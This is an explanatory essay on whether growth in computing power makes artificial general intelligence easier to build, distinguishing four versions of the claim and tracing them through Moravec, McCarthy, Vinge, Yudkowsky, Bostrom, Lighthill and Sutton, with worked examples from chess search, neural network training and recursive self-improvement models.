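# Does More Computing Power Make Artificial General Intelligence Easier to Build?

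## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers on AI have long argued that programming one becomes easier as computers get faster. They reason that a slow machine would need an extremely efficient program to do what a human mind does, while a fast enough machine could use a cruder, less efficient one. At some speed, the methods that programmers already know would be good enough. Several of these writers add that such a machine could then take over the work of improving itself. If they are right, anyone forecasting AGI should follow chip production at least as closely as published research.

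The claim has several versions, and people often defend a strong one with evidence that supports only a weak one. Telling the versions apart requires defining a few terms.

### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which include analysing data, writing and programming but not physical work such as lifting boxes. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, but a single system would if it could keep a shop's accounts, learn a new card game from the rule sheet and do nearly any other cognitive task as well as a competent person.

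Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into some purpose. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a decimal point. Pricing 1.5 kilos of apples at $2.40 a kilo takes one FLOP. A computer's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and speed multiplied by running time gives compute, much as the flow from a tap multiplied by the minutes gives the water in the bath. A slow machine that runs for a year therefore delivers as much compute as a machine 365 times as fast that runs for a day. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the chips, software and data centres together. Only the narrower sense fits into a formula.)

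Training is the process by which an AI model learns from data. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers as it works through examples. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or take an action. Training compute is the total computation used to produce the model, while inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs it. A developer could therefore have enough compute to build a system but not enough to run it.

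Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys. Compute can grow without any improvement in price-performance if somebody spends more. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the research group Epoch AI, treats investment and price-performance separately, then combines them to estimate the "physical FLOP" available in a given year. A laboratory that spends four times as much on chips that are three times as fast per dollar gets twelve times the speed, but only the factor of three comes from better hardware.

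Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Epoch AI's overview page *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in this category, along with better algorithms in the strict sense. Effective compute is the compute actually in use multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, a formula also given in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a laboratory has 100 units of compute and methods three times as efficient as the old ones, it has 300 units of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed 300 units to reach the same capability.

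"The same capability" is ambiguous, though. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the problem that how much compute a new method saves could depend on the benchmark, the standard test on which researchers compare systems. A method might cut the compute for labelling photographs to a tenth and save none for translation. Because AGI would have to handle nearly every cognitive task, it is doubtful that one number can express how good the available methods are. The simple picture that follows nevertheless assumes that one number can.

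### The claim as a curve

A combination lock with ten dials and ten digits on each dial has ten billion possible combinations. A thief who knows one digit has a tenth as many to try, and one who knows all ten needs a single try. Speed and knowledge can substitute for each other at a fixed rate, because trying combinations ten times as fast shortens the search exactly as much as knowing one more digit.

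The claim about AGI has the same form. For a fixed capability, it can be drawn on a graph with compute, K, on the horizontal axis and software knowledge, S, on the vertical axis, where S is everything people understand about how to write the program. Some pairs of K and S are enough to build the system, and the lower edge of the region they form is the trade-off curve. Along this curve, the required knowledge falls as compute rises, so a very powerful machine is enough even with a clumsy program, while a modest machine requires a brilliant one. Software difficulty is the insight and programming work still missing at a given K, shown by the vertical gap between what people already know and the curve.

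In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay on self-improving AI, Yudkowsky (1998) describes nearly the same relation when he suggests defining a program's efficiency by the computing power it needs to reach a given level of intelligence. He thinks it improbable that any human could write a self-improving AI for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer, though a vastly superhuman mind might. The left end of the curve may well include points that no human programmer will ever reach.

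The world's actual position is a dot on this graph. Better and more plentiful hardware moves the dot right, and research moves it up. The transcension point (Yudkowsky's "Transcend Point") arrives when the dot touches the curve for an AI that keeps improving itself.

That curve may differ from the curve for AGI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, describes a "seed AI" that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself to become more intelligent, so the world could reach the point of self-improvement before it had AGI. The reverse is also possible, since an AGI might improve itself a little and then stall. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a case in which self-improvement never runs away. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then after time T it has grown roughly as T log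 T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

### Four versions of the claim

The weakest version, the minimum claim, is that no program achieves AGI with less than a certain amount of compute. Yudkowsky makes this kind of claim about his Transcend Point, which he thinks "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power". Hardly anyone could deny that a minimum exists, since a program that performs no operations does nothing. The open question is how large it is. Estimates of how much computation a human brain performs bear on that question, as would a proof that some indispensable task takes at least a certain number of steps. An AGI running on a cheap laptop would largely answer it, by showing that the minimum is no more than such a laptop provides.

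The minimum claim is compatible with an L-shaped curve, on which AGI is impossible to build below the minimum compute and gets no easier to build above it. A world with ten thousand times the minimum compute but one missing idea still couldn't build AGI. When someone found the idea, a great deal of computing power would already be available, a situation that writers on the subject call a hardware overhang. If the curve instead slopes down smoothly all the way, the first program to work is an inefficient one that uses all the available compute, and the overhang at that moment is small.

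The second version, the trade-off claim, is that more compute lowers the insight required, so the curve does slope. It is close to a logical truth that more compute cannot raise the knowledge required, provided that the larger machine is no harder to program, because its owners can leave the extra capacity idle and run what they would have run on the smaller one. Whether more compute lowers the requirement, and how steeply, is an empirical question. The best evidence would be cases in which people with the same knowledge but different machines attempted the same problem, and those with more compute succeeded with simpler methods. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because K and S tend to rise together over the years, so a later success could be due entirely to S. Problems that remained unsolved on ever larger machines for lack of the same idea would count against the claim.

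The third version, the exponential claim, introduces time: software difficulty falls by a constant fraction every so many years. For hardware alone to cause this, the trade-off claim must hold, compute must grow exponentially, and the trade-off curve must have one particular shape. Testing the exponential claim directly would mean measuring the work that one fixed target takes at three or more dates, since any two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential.

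The last claim, the main-driver claim, is that growth in compute accounts for most of the progress in AI. It concerns the path of the dot and leaves the shape of the curve open. If, over some period, compute grows 100-fold and methods become ten times as efficient, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, and compute supplies two of the three factors of ten. Testing the claim therefore means comparing measured algorithmic progress with the growth of compute over the same years. This calculation assumes that the two contributions can be separated, but they may not be separable. Epoch AI points out that the gain from a new method can change with the amount of training compute, in which case no single efficiency figure fits the calculation.

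Inferring one of these claims from another is usually a mistake. Compute could be the main driver of progress even if the curve were L-shaped, provided all the ideas were already known and only the hardware was missing. A steep curve doesn't guarantee that compute accounted for most of the progress, because insights might be arriving even faster.

### Why exponential hardware growth is not enough

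If compute doubles every two years for 20 years, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A program can then be 1,024 times less efficient and still reach the same capability, by the definition of effective compute. Statistics about chips don't show how much less human insight it would take to build such a program.

Say that AGI is ten insights away on today's hardware, and that each tenfold rise in compute removes the need for one of them, as with the digits of the lock. A factor of 1,024 is a shade over three tenfold rises, so about three insights go and seven remain. After t years the number still missing is

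10 − log₁₀(2^(t/2)) ≈ 10 − 0.15t

which is a straight line. The next 20 years remove three more, and hardware alone would need about 66 years to remove all ten. Compute has grown exponentially the whole time, and difficulty has fallen at a plodding, constant rate.

If difficulty instead falls as the inverse square root of compute, every fourfold rise in compute halves the work left to do. After 20 years, compute has grown 1,024-fold. The square root of 1,024 is 32, so difficulty has fallen to 1/32 of its starting value, and a project that would have taken 3,200 person-years takes 100. Difficulty halves every four years, so the exponential claim is true in this case.

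A curve can also flatten out. *The Plan to Singularity* leans towards such a curve. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to take a tremendous amount of original design, and denied that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". As an invented illustration, suppose 60% of the original difficulty is work that no amount of compute can replace, and only the other 40% falls as the inverse square root of compute. The table gives the share of the original difficulty that remains under each assumption, with no new insights from researchers.

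| Years | Growth in compute | One insight in ten per tenfold rise | Inverse square root | Inverse square root above a 60% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32 | 85% | 18% | 67% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 70% | 3% | 61% |
| 40 | about 1 million | 40% | 0.1% | 60% |

The hardware is identical in every column, so the results differ because of the shape of the curve. A short record can be misleading about that shape. After ten years, the case with the floor looks much more promising than the lock-like case, but by year 40 it has fallen well behind and will never improve much again.

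Research continues while hardware improves. If researchers in the lock-like case also find one of the missing insights every ten years, all ten are gone in about 40 years instead of 66, with compute having removed six and researchers four. In this hypothetical case, compute is the main driver of progress, yet software difficulty never falls exponentially.

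## Who first argued it, and in what form?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, seems to have been the first to argue the claim at length. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that the computers in AI laboratories fell short of the human brain by a factor of about a million, and he blamed that shortage for the field's disappointing results. He wrote that many people in the early days of AI had thought their machines might be much too small, but that researchers had since stopped mentioning it, partly because it could make AI look impractical and cost them their funding.

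### A million-fold shortage

Moravec based one estimate on vision. He estimated that the eye and brain process ten pictures a second, each with a million points, and perform about a thousand simple operations on every picture, such as subtracting the local average brightness from each point. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided by 16, because a program might not need every operation on every part of the picture, and arrived at 100,000 PDP-10s. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, gave a gap of about a factor of a million for the whole brain.

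Moravec thought the gap in computing power made AI harder to develop. Brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, he said, but no machine could run them in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore spent their effort looking for solutions that needed less computation, sometimes with no evidence that any existed. He compared this to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine has to be superbly designed, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", and its builders can learn from flying a bad aeroplane how to make a better one.

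He also described how programmers use more machine time to save their own. A program was easier to write in Lisp, a language close to human reasoning, than in the machine's own code, but under an interpreter the Lisp version needed 10 to 100 times as many computers to do the same job. This is the trade-off claim applied to a single program, and any programmer of the period could have confirmed it. However, it applies only when somebody already knows the method. Whether a faster computer can make up for a method that nobody has thought of is a much harder question.

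Moravec partly answers it in his remarks on design. Finding the best arrangement of many parts can require examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. In a hypothetical design with 30 parts and two options for each, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A designer who works out the parts in three separate groups of ten examines only 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, plus a little overall planning. The result will probably be larger and less efficient than the best of the billion, so this shortcut suits a designer with spare capacity.

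He expected the programs built this way to speed up later work. Better compilers would turn clumsy code into fast code, and programs such as MACSYMA, which did algebra, would help with the theory. The early results would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". This is recognisably the idea behind the transcension point, although he named no threshold at which the process would run without people.

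A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), appeared within three weeks. It is a short file from the Stanford laboratory's computer, stored under the initials JMC, so it is almost certainly by John McCarthy, the laboratory's director. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He called Moravec's statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

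McCarthy also had a way to check this. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need a thousand operations of 160 seconds each to process one picture, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on one photograph by letting the program run that long.

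This is a good objection to the claim that the solutions were known, but it weakens the rest of the argument less. Moravec wanted faster machines largely so that people could compare rival schemes by experiment, and comparing many schemes was impractical when each picture took 44 hours. McCarthy seems to have recognized this. He rejected Moravec's minimum because he thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase.

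Moravec himself said that computers had improved tenfold every five years, yet the results of AI research had been "embarrassingly sparse". If more power steadily made the problem easier, some of that improvement should have shown in the results. His explanation was that the machines were still vastly inadequate, which fits a threshold better than gradual improvement. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the idea that existing hardware was enough could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

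Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was less confident that computing power alone would be enough. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware was as powerful as a brain, though he mentioned one far-fetched exception, a mind that ran very slowly on a weaker machine. He thought it much more likely that the software would be tricky to devise and would take many false starts. In that case, self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

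Vinge's wording doesn't make clear why they would have to wait. The surplus power might let imperfect programmers succeed, which would be the trade-off claim. Or the programming might just take years, while computers go on improving whether or not that helps.

### A loop between intelligence and efficiency

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) is a reply to Max More, a futurist who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered by relating a self-improving AI's power (its hardware), efficiency and intelligence to one another.

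Power and efficiency together determine intelligence. Efficiency rises with intelligence, because a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code. Power stays fixed in the short run, since new chips take months to arrive. So a small gain in intelligence makes the AI slightly more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. If each round adds much less than the one before, the process tapers off, and Yudkowsky calls the AI "bottlenecked". At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce an equal or greater gain, or at least one large enough to keep the process going.

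He gave no equations, but a simple version is easy to write. Suppose that intelligence is power times efficiency, I = P × E, and that one extra unit of intelligence lets the AI add g units of efficiency. Its programmers now make some improvement that raises I by one unit. The AI adds g to its efficiency, which raises I by a further P × g. Call this product r. The next round adds r², the one after that r³, and the total gain is

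1 + r + r² + r³ + …

With r = 0.5 the sum is 2, so the AI doubles the programmers' improvement and then stops improving. The improvement has no limit while r stays at 1 or more.

In this version, the same program can stall on one computer and take off on a more powerful one. If g is 0.01, a machine with a power of 50 gives r = 0.5, and the program stalls. A machine with a power of 100 gives r = 1, and the program takes off. This would explain why Yudkowsky thought the Transcend Point almost certainly needs a minimum of power. Doubling P also has the same effect on r as doubling g, which would explain his remark that raw power may affect the AI's course as much as all the complexities of its architecture.

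All of this depends on the multiplication, though. If intelligence instead grows with the logarithm of P × E, a 1% gain in efficiency adds the same amount of intelligence on a small computer as on a huge one, although the AI on the huge one starts at a higher level. Yudkowsky subtitled the essay *A Series of Educated Guesses* and didn't argue for one formula over another, so his minimum is a plausible guess about a function that nobody had measured.

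He also didn't think that power was the main obstacle. He expected a self-improving AI to get stuck on architecture, the overall design of its mind. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb in several fields but couldn't program itself to handle a new one. A stuck AI might try "brute time", searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, which is equivalent to having ten times the power. But Yudkowsky warned that this might not be enough if the problem lay deep in the architecture. He therefore doubted that power could replace insight into architecture, where he thought insight was most lacking.

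He then asked how much computing power a seed AI would need, and considered two cases. In one, human programmers do a worse job than whatever process wires up the brain. Their crude imitation might need a hundred times the brain's power, perhaps a tenth of the Internet's twenty years later, and still run very slowly. Once it passed the Transcend Point, however, it would advance far very quickly. By the time it became as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would fit into 1% of the machine, leaving the rest free.

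In the opposite case, human programmers are better than the process that wires the brain, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It has no spare capacity to expand into. It may also be unable to improve on the efficiency its programmers gave it, so it could stay at the human level through two or three further doublings of hardware. Yudkowsky thought it would eventually surpass that level, within ten years at most.

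Oddly, worse programmers produce a more explosive AI. More's doubt about an immediate jump is therefore reasonable if programmers are good and hardware is scarce, but much less reasonable if programmers are bad and hardware is plentiful. The two cases also suggest a rough trade-off between skill and hardware, in which crude programming needs a thousand times as much compute as skilled programming. But Yudkowsky offered them as alternative guesses about how good human programmers are, not as options a project could choose between.

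As evidence that extra computation improves ability, he cited the chess machine Deep Thought, whose play had improved in kind as well as degree when its builders gave a simple search enough computing power. This is real evidence, but it comes from a game with fixed rules and a clear result. A program looking for a better design for its own mind has no equally clear test of success.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later used a similar word with a different meaning. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), "Transcension" refers to the whole transition from the present human condition to a world transformed by advanced technology and minds greater than human, not to a threshold at which software and hardware suffice for self-improvement. The paper is about the ethics that should guide this transition.

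Yudkowsky meant another of his ideas from the period, "Recursive Moore's Law", as an illustration, though it looks like a much stronger claim about hardware. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings ends within three years. When the economist Robin Hanson challenged the argument, Yudkowsky (1998) replied on a mailing list on 18 September 1998 that it was "an introduction/illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback". He agreed that nothing justified assuming that the 18-month doubling time would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers.

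The same message contains the closest thing in any of these texts to an estimate of how much development time extra computing power would save. Yudkowsky thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. With substantially less power, he thought it would probably take ten. He showed no calculation, and "substantially less" is too vague to tell how much time a given increase in power would save. But the estimate shows that he thought better hardware would save programmers time, and that he didn't regard the brain's level as a hard minimum.

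### Brute force as a fallback

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000), Yudkowsky denied that simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He said earlier researchers had believed in such principles because they worked on computers less powerful than a modern pocket calculator, and so naturally adopted theories of the mind that promised success on those machines.

Moravec had thought the same small computers made intelligence look harder than it was, because researchers had to hunt for shortcuts that might not exist. Yudkowsky thought they made it look simpler than it was, because only a simple theory would fit on them. If Moravec is right, a bigger computer removes much of the difficulty, but on Yudkowsky's view it mostly lets people make a proper attempt at a problem that is still hard.

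Yudkowsky did see uses for hardware in his plan. He hoped for "scalable software", which would improve in quality as its owners gave it faster machines, so that a company could "throw hardware at a late software project". At the last stage, when the seed AI showed promise, its makers would run it on the computers they already had, or rent a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If even the best available machine was too small, they would continue their research and try again on a better one. A lack of hardware could thus delay a finished design, but more hardware wouldn't have produced the design. In a note added after July 2000, he wrote that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and he attributed the change to a better understanding of the problem.

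Yet in the same document Yudkowsky proposed a "brute-force" seed AI. He feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would arrive before AI and lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. Nanotechnology would also make enormously powerful computers possible. He therefore suggested designing a seed AI in advance, before any computer could run it. On a nanocomputer, it would compensate for its poor intelligence by searching far more widely, and might improve itself to human level.

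Yudkowsky modelled his argument on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and concluded that it was "approximately one billionth as smart". The usual figure for Deep Blue is about 200 million positions a second, which would make the ratio a hundred million. Either ratio measures how much search it takes to replace a champion's judgement at chess. There was no such number for redesigning a mind, and Yudkowsky left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence at all, though he thought it "worth a shot".

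The proposal contradicts Yudkowsky's view of hardware less than it seems to. The brute-force AI would still need what he called the potential for intelligence, an ability to understand what in itself needs improving, and people would have to design that. Enormous computing power might then make a poor version of the ability useful. He applied the trade-off claim to an extreme amount of compute, as an emergency measure, while denying that hardware would be enough for the ordinary project to succeed.

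### How much understanding a bigger computer saves

Yudkowsky (2008) stated the trade-off claim most clearly, in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* published a decade after *Singularity Analysis*. He thought it extremely questionable that large computers were what would make AI possible. He believed outsiders talked about hardware because its progress is easy to measure, unlike progress in understanding. He asked readers to think of AI as requiring a minimum amount of understanding, which falls as hardware improves, rather than a minimum amount of hardware. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, with no understanding.

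That is the previous section's sloping curve with its axes swapped, without the emphasis on a "basic minimum of power" from ten years earlier. The natural selection example is the strongest support any of these writers found for the far end of the curve, because it shows that the understanding required can in principle fall to zero. It doesn't show that the requirement falls by a useful amount with computers anyone could build. Yudkowsky expected AI to remain hard until somebody built it, because people willing to make a tremendous effort would succeed before it became easy.

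The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware. He attributed AI's failures in the 1970s to machines that could not possibly have been powerful enough. He treated adequate computing power as necessary but not sufficient, adding that an AI modelled on the brain would also need suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and rich sensory input.

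In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and wrote that hardware can to some extent substitute for software, so better hardware lowers the minimum skill needed to write a seed AI. Fast computers might also encourage methods that generate and discard huge numbers of candidates, and these methods take less understanding to use. Both he and Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, because a team that succeeds with little understanding of its own program may have little idea how to control it.

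Neither of them said how fast the required understanding falls. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) was still proposing to formalise return-on-investment curves as the next step in the wider debate about self-improving AI. Each side could then state which underlying models it thinks past observations have ruled out.

Sorted by the four versions of the claim, the authors' positions look like this.

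| Author and date | Minimum | Trade-off | Exponential | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Yes, about a million times a 1976 computer | Yes | Not stated | Leans that way |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, probably the level of the brain | Unclear | Not stated | Leans that way |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Yes, size unknown | Yes, but perhaps not for architecture | Not stated | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Yes, size unknown | Yes, as a fallback | Not stated | No |
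| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Sets the question aside | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes | Not clearly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Not his concern here | Yes, "to some extent" | Not stated | Not stated |

Vinge is in the last column because he based his forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on the trend in hardware. Moravec came closer to stating the argument outright in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), two decades after his first essay. He held that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and he expected cheap machines with the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The matching pace doesn't show that faster hardware caused the improvement, however, because methods were also getting better during those years.

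The column for the exponential claim is empty, and a published text that makes it is hard to find. In a joke attributed to Yudkowsky, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, but that decline is linear. Someone could construct the exponential version from Moravec's 1976 essay. Computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and programs take less time to write when they don't have to be efficient, so perhaps the time needed to build AGI also falls tenfold every five years. Moravec never drew that conclusion, and his own example is evidence against it. A programmer who accepts a program 100 times slower can move from machine code to Lisp, but there is no reason to expect that accepting another factor of 100 would make programming easier by as much again.

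## How could more computing power make the programming problem easier?

For computing power to save more work than a switch to Lisp does, programmers need ways to have machines do some of the thinking that people do now. Researchers have tried or proposed at least five: letting a program search through possibilities, training a network on data, testing more of their own ideas, having a program look for better algorithms, and copying a brain.

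### Searching instead of judging

A strong chess player often sees the right move at once. A program without that judgement can instead try every legal move, every reply and every answer to the reply, and score the position at the end of each line. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Even a crude scoring rule may be enough if the program looks far enough ahead. For example, the rule doesn't need to detect that a bishop is in danger if the search reaches the move that captures it.

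Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of its 1997 match against Kasparov. The usual figure of 200 million is close to its speed in quiet positions. Kasparov could examine about three positions a second, according to the American Physical Society. Deep Blue therefore searched about 42 million times as fast as Kasparov, and it won narrowly, by 3½ games to 2½.

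That ratio makes search look more powerful than it was, because Deep Blue's designers had also built a lot of chess knowledge into it. Its scoring rule weighed more than 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chess chips, but they thought the search was already good enough, so they spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the scoring rule. Speed and knowledge both improved between the matches, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible for the win.

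The number of possible chess positions grows exponentially with each move a program looks ahead. A position is usually estimated to have about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, there are 35 positions to examine one move ahead, 35² or 1,225 two moves ahead, and 35ⁿ after n moves. In three minutes, Deep Blue could follow every line to an average depth of 12.2 moves. Examining all 35¹²·² positions at that depth, about 7 × 10¹⁸, would have taken it more than 1,700 years.

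Deep Blue finished its search in three minutes because it skipped nearly all of the positions. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, which is roughly what a full search would need if each position had only seven legal moves. Pruning and similar tricks, which people invented, had reduced the work by a factor of about 300 million, more than the difference in speed between Deep Blue and Kasparov.

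Even if a program considers only seven moves at each position instead of 35, searching one move deeper takes seven times the computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, a programmer waits about five and a half years for each extra move of depth. As with the combination lock, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in depth.

This growth in possibilities is called the combinatorial explosion. In a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the mathematician James Lighthill blamed it for much of AI's disappointing record. It had badly limited programs that proved theorems by pure logic. Lighthill reported that the people most involved saw the explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that did work relied on large stores of human knowledge about the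 problem. Chess programs then played like good club amateurs. Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written their scoring rules, and less to the computer's speed.

McCarthy opened his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* by noting that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers, but the arithmetic of branching doesn't depend on Lighthill's expertise. Later chess programs are better evidence against him, because they show that the combinatorial explosion slowed progress in chess without stopping it. In 1988 Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searching about 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was 180 times as fast. With seven moves per position, that speedup adds fewer than three moves of depth, but combined with a much better scoring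 rule, it was enough to beat the world champion.

Lighthill's argument is stronger outside games. A programmer can write down the rules of chess on a page, and the program can then compute exactly what each move will do. Nobody has such rules for running a school. To search many steps ahead there, a program needs some model of what its actions would lead to, and a faster computer doesn't provide one.

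### Learning instead of hand-coding

Lighthill also thought computer recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". A programmer who tries to write rules for recognising a 7 has to account for sevens that have a bar through the stem, lean over or look like ones. Machine learning removes the need for programmers to write those rules.

A small network for the job might take the brightness of each of the 784 points in a 28-by-28 image, combine them in 100 intermediate units, and combine those into ten outputs, one for each digit. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one value affects the next. With one more adjustable number for each unit, there are

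784 × 100 + 100 + 100 × 10 + 10 = 79,510

numbers to set. The weights start out random. The training program shows the network an image, measures the error in its answer, and works out for every weight w how a small increase would change that error. It then adjusts each weight by the rule

new w = old w − η × (change in error per unit change in w)

where η is a small step size that the programmer chooses. After some hundreds of thousands of these adjustments, a network of this size typically gets well over nine in ten new digits right.

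The program that does this is a few dozen lines long in a modern language, and none of them describe the shape of a 7. With labelled pictures of letters or shoes and a different number of outputs, the same code would produce a network that recognizes those instead.

Each adjustment takes about six FLOP per weight, or half a million in all. Ten passes through 60,000 labelled images take roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which a laptop doing 100 billion FLOP a second can finish in three seconds. A computer of Lighthill's day doing 100,000 FLOP a second would have needed about a month, if it had enough memory. That was feasible, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole reason nobody did it. The method for training networks with intermediate units was not yet in general use, and nobody had 60,000 labelled digits to train one on.

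Learning is limited by the training data and by how the network handles cases the data don't cover. The 79,510 numbers can fit the same training images in many ways, and only some of them work on a new person's handwriting. Researchers influence whether they get one that works by choosing the network's layout and the training examples, largely by trial and error. Errors fall predictably as networks and their training data grow, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws, but people still have to find the additional data.

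### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works), generalized from search and learning to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason was that the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers make the quickest gains by building in what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, he claimed, that knowledge stops helping and even hinders progress, and methods that can use more computation do better.

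His four cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He describes Deep Blue as a victory of massive search over programs that relied on human understanding of chess. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search, until programs combined it with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results how to judge positions. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes with networks that build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole image.

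Go is the best of these cases for Sutton's argument, because self-play produces a scoring rule by computation, and Lighthill had credited that part of a chess program to human skill. Chess is weaker evidence than Sutton suggests, because the team behind Deep Blue spent so long on its scoring rule.

Four successes chosen in hindsight may not be typical. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepted that the lesson had repeatedly held true but asked which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, while speech and vision have plenty of recorded examples.

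Lighthill's survey allows a rough check of Sutton's lesson, because it listed AI's failures decades before Sutton wrote. Learned systems now do well at handwriting, speech and machine translation, which were all on the list. Robots have improved much more slowly at coordinating hand and eye, which was also on it. The lesson therefore holds for some problems that Sutton didn't choose, but progress seems to take longer where examples are hard to collect.

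A different objection is that people had to invent the general methods, including pruning, the rule for adjusting weights, convolution and self-play. Sutton agrees. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. This makes the lesson easier to defend but less helpful to anyone who hopes that hardware will replace insight. Insight into learning stays valuable as computers get faster, unlike insight into chess or speech. The total amount of insight required might still fall, because one good idea about learning can serve many problems.

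Sutton isn't sure that large language models (LLMs) are the lesson's greatest success, though they look like it. These networks learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen as a result, and that it has no goal that would make one action better than another.

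Patel replied that developers can start from an LLM and then train it by reward, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because finding a proof is largely computation, while an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions do. He conceded that nothing in principle stops anyone from starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly. He admitted he was speculating about why. He also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70.

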